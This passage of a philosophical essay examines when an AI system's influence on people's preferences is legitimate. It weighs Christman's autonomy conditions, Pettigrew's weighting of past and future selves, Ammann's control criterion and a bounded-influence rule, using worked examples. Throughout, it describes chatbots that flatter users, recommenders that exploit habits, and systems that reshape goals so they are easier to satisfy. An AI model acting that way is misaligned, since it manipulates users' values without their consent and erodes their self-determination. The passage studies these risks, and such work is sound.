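Christman (1991), in *Autonomy and Personal History*, looks at how a preference developed rather than what it is for. Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes Christman's three conditions for a person to be autonomous with respect to a desire. First, the person did not resist the desire's development when paying attention to the process, or would not have resisted if they had paid attention. Second, their lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection. Third, their self-reflection is minimally rational and free of self-deception.

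These conditions could distinguish between the two raters. The first could review her week at the complaints desk and see nothing to resist, while the second might well have resisted if he had noticed that the supervisor's compliments were changing his taste. The conditions could also distinguish Bob from Diana, if Bob would have resisted becoming a conspiracy theorist and Diana would not have resisted coming to enjoy exercise. They can do this because they use information about the person's history that the dynamic-reward model omits.

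Manipulation can be thorough enough to change the person's view of the manipulation. Christman raises this problem for a rival account, on which a desire is autonomous if the person still identifies with it after learning where it came from. Someone who has undergone severe conditioning might pass that test. Requiring that a person's desires fit together does not help, since a manipulator could produce a whole life of consistent desires. Christman's second condition is meant to solve the problem by excluding reflection that the manipulation has impaired.

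That answer works well for drugs or hypnosis, but less clearly for a chatbot. A constantly agreeable assistant may leave people able to reflect but give them little reason to. Developers would have to decide whether that counts as inhibiting self-reflection.

Some philosophers would rather list processes that always destroy autonomy, whatever the person thinks of them. Christman replies that, for any such process, he can imagine someone who autonomously wants to form choices that way. A familiar example is a smoker who hires a hypnotist to remove the desire for cigarettes. A list that banned hypnosis would stop the smoker from acting on their own judgement.

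Another objection is that the account requires more self-knowledge than most people have. Christman discusses this in *Autonomy, Self-Knowledge, and Liberal Legitimacy*. The original conditions already soften the demand, because people need not have examined a desire as long as they would have accepted how it developed if they had. He later proposed a weaker requirement, under which people need not identify with a desire but must not feel alienated from it. Quante (2013) criticises that change in *Autonomous by Default*.

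An AI developer cannot observe which changes someone would have resisted. The closest practical substitute is probably to tell people in advance how a system might change them and let them refuse. This protects people from covert influence, but it only works for changes that developers can foresee.

### Dividing authority among past and future selves

The philosopher Richard Pettigrew doubts that any one version of a person should decide. His *Nudging for changing selves* (2022) examines a test for government nudges, which steer people's choices without removing any options. Under the test, a nudge is legitimate if people would judge themselves better off afterwards, given good information and time to reflect. But a nudge can also change the preferences people use to judge it. Pettigrew imagines a government that nudges someone who prefers to remain childless into adopting a child. The new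 parent loves the child and is glad of the nudge, so the nudge passes the test, even though the government steered the person towards something they did not want. Final reward has the same flaw, because it also relies on the preferences a person ends up with.

Pettigrew argues that the obvious fix, requiring approval both before and after the nudge, fails too. It would also let Diana's objection when tired rule out the nudge, however grateful she was later.

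In *Autonomy for Changing Selves* (2021), he recommends treating a person as a series of selves who share decisions. Each self rates an option, and the person chooses the option with the highest weighted average,

U(option) = Σ_i w_i u_i(option),

where u_i is the rating from self i and the weights w_i add up to one. The average for each option includes the future selves who would exist if the person chose it.

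The method's result for Bob depends entirely on the weights. Let w be the combined weight of his past and present selves, and assume they all share his original view. The average for conversion is −100w + 100(1 − w), or 100 − 200w. If the system does nothing, no converted Bob exists, and the average is 10. Conversion therefore wins if w is below 45%. Suppose every year of Bob's life counts equally and he expects to live to 80. At 30, his past makes up 37.5% of his life, so the system should convert him. At 40, it makes up 50%, so the system should leave him alone.

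Pettigrew acknowledges that his approach raises the question of how to set the weights. Giving Bob's present self more weight would protect him, but would also make it harder for anyone to outgrow their current values. The calculation also assumes that a rating of 100 means the same to both Bobs. Carroll and colleagues point out that the original Bob could exaggerate his objection to stop the conversion, and the converted Bob could exaggerate his approval in return, without end.

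The philosopher Goldstein considers this framework promising for AI systems that let people change their goals, but he also warns that a system that maximises satisfaction across present and future goals can gain by making the future goals easier to satisfy. One of his remedies is to penalise such changes. The penalty would discourage a system from making users fond of flattery, which is easy to provide, but it might also discourage the system from introducing someone to an inexpensive hobby.

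We could also ask people which preferences they would prefer to have, as Ashton and Franklin suggest with their example of someone who would like to enjoy mushrooms. Pettigrew objects that these higher-order preferences often change too. A parent usually prefers to be someone who loves their child, and a converted Bob may be proud of having seen through the official story. Asking before the change works for the mushrooms, but it again lets the earlier self decide.

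It also matters who makes the decision. A person who adopts a child chooses to take a chance on their own future values, but a company that uses the same formula to decide whether to change its customers makes that choice for them.

### Being able to stop the change

Ammann argues in *The Value Change Problem* that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of values nor prevent legitimate ones. The second requirement rules out the lock-in that optimizing for initial reward can produce. The legitimacy of a change depends on how it happens, not on whether the new values are good. It depends mainly on how much control people have over the process, including whether they can slow, stop or redirect it.

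For example, a man who is bored by jazz suspects he is missing something, so he listens attentively for several weeks and comes to love it. A woman comes to love jazz because a cult uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members venerate it. They end up with the same taste, but only the man could have stopped whenever he liked. Someone whose video recommendations gradually lead them to become obsessed with jazz is an intermediate case. Nobody forces them to watch, but the system may exploit habits that make it hard to stop.

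The criterion is hard to apply to people who do not want to be able to change course later. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Her original request is pointless if she can always reverse it, but if she can't, the assistant is enforcing wishes she may no longer have.

A strict version would also reject some good changes, such as pressing a button that made everyone peaceful, because nobody would have taken part in the change. Ammann accepts this, arguing that giving up on legitimacy would risk much worse outcomes. Education is a harder case, since children rarely choose to go to school, and the supervisor in the tax example sent the first rater to the complaints desk without asking her. Ammann treats self-determination as a starting point and plans to examine parenting and education.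 Legitimacy may also come in degrees, so that a change in a student's preferences is more legitimate if the student can question the teacher than if the student can only obey.

### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, propose limiting how much an AI system may change people. Their bounded-influence rule compares a policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each time t, it measures the gap between the person's expected preferences under the two policies:

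Δ(t) = d(E[θ_t under π], E[θ_t under π₀]),

where d is some measure of distance. The sum of the gaps over time must not exceed a budget B, and no single gap may exceed a limit δ_max.

Suppose a good AI tutor leads a student to love mathematics. On a scale from 0 to 1, the student's interest rises by 0.1 a week for five weeks, then stays 0.5 above what it would have been without the tutor. Suppose also that a chatbot's flattery raises a user's taste for agreement by 0.3 in the first week, and the increase lasts. The table compares the two over ten weeks, using inaction as the baseline.

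| | Largest gap | Sum of the gaps | Result if δ_max = 0.4 and B = 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student with a good tutor | 0.5 | 4.0 | Exceeds both limits |
| User with a flattering chatbot | 0.3 | 3.0 | Stays within both limits |

The rule blocks the tutor and permits the flattery. Lower limits would block both, and higher limits would permit both. Because the budget counts the gap again every week, it is particularly strict about lasting changes, which good teachers often aim for.

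Kanwal and Tran anticipate part of this problem and suggest comparing an educational system with a human tutor instead of with inaction. If a good human tutor would have inspired the student equally, the gap is zero and the AI tutor passes. If we also compare the flattering chatbot with a candid adviser who would have left the user's taste unchanged, the chatbot's total remains 3.0. With a budget of 1, the tutor now passes and the chatbot fails, as they should. But we could choose these baselines only because we already knew which influence was good. If the chatbot's developer chose other flattering chatbots as the baseline, the flattery would pass too.

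Another drawback of the human-tutor baseline is that distance from it counts the same in either direction. An AI tutor that inspired students more than a human tutor does would use up its budget, just as one that bored them would.

Another problem is that the limit on each gap restricts how far preferences can be from the baseline at any moment, whereas Kanwal and Tran intend it to limit the speed of change. Limiting the weekly change to 0.2 instead would allow the tutor's steady progress and block the chatbot's sudden jump. But it would still permit slow flattery, and it would penalise a student who came to love mathematics in a single lesson.

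The rule can also miss harm to a few users if a developer estimates expected preferences across all of them. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, 2% of users were susceptible. If a chatbot shifted only those users' preferences, by 0.5 each, the average gap would be 0.01.

Besides bounded influence, Kanwal and Tran propose four other constraints. One of them, epistemic integrity, better distinguishes the tutor from the chatbot. It forbids a system from increasing factual errors in the beliefs that shape people's preferences. This allows the tutor's influence if what it teaches is true, but not the chatbot's if its praise convinces the user that a hopeless business plan is sound. However, the rule doesn't cover moral disagreements, so it might not apply when a chatbot convinces someone that they behaved well in a quarrel.

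A further rule requires people to endorse what happened, judging by their final preferences. The student would probably endorse it, but a user who has come to enjoy flattery might too, for the same reason that the converted Bob approves of his conversion. If that user believes nothing false and the change in taste is small enough, the flattery could satisfy all three rules.
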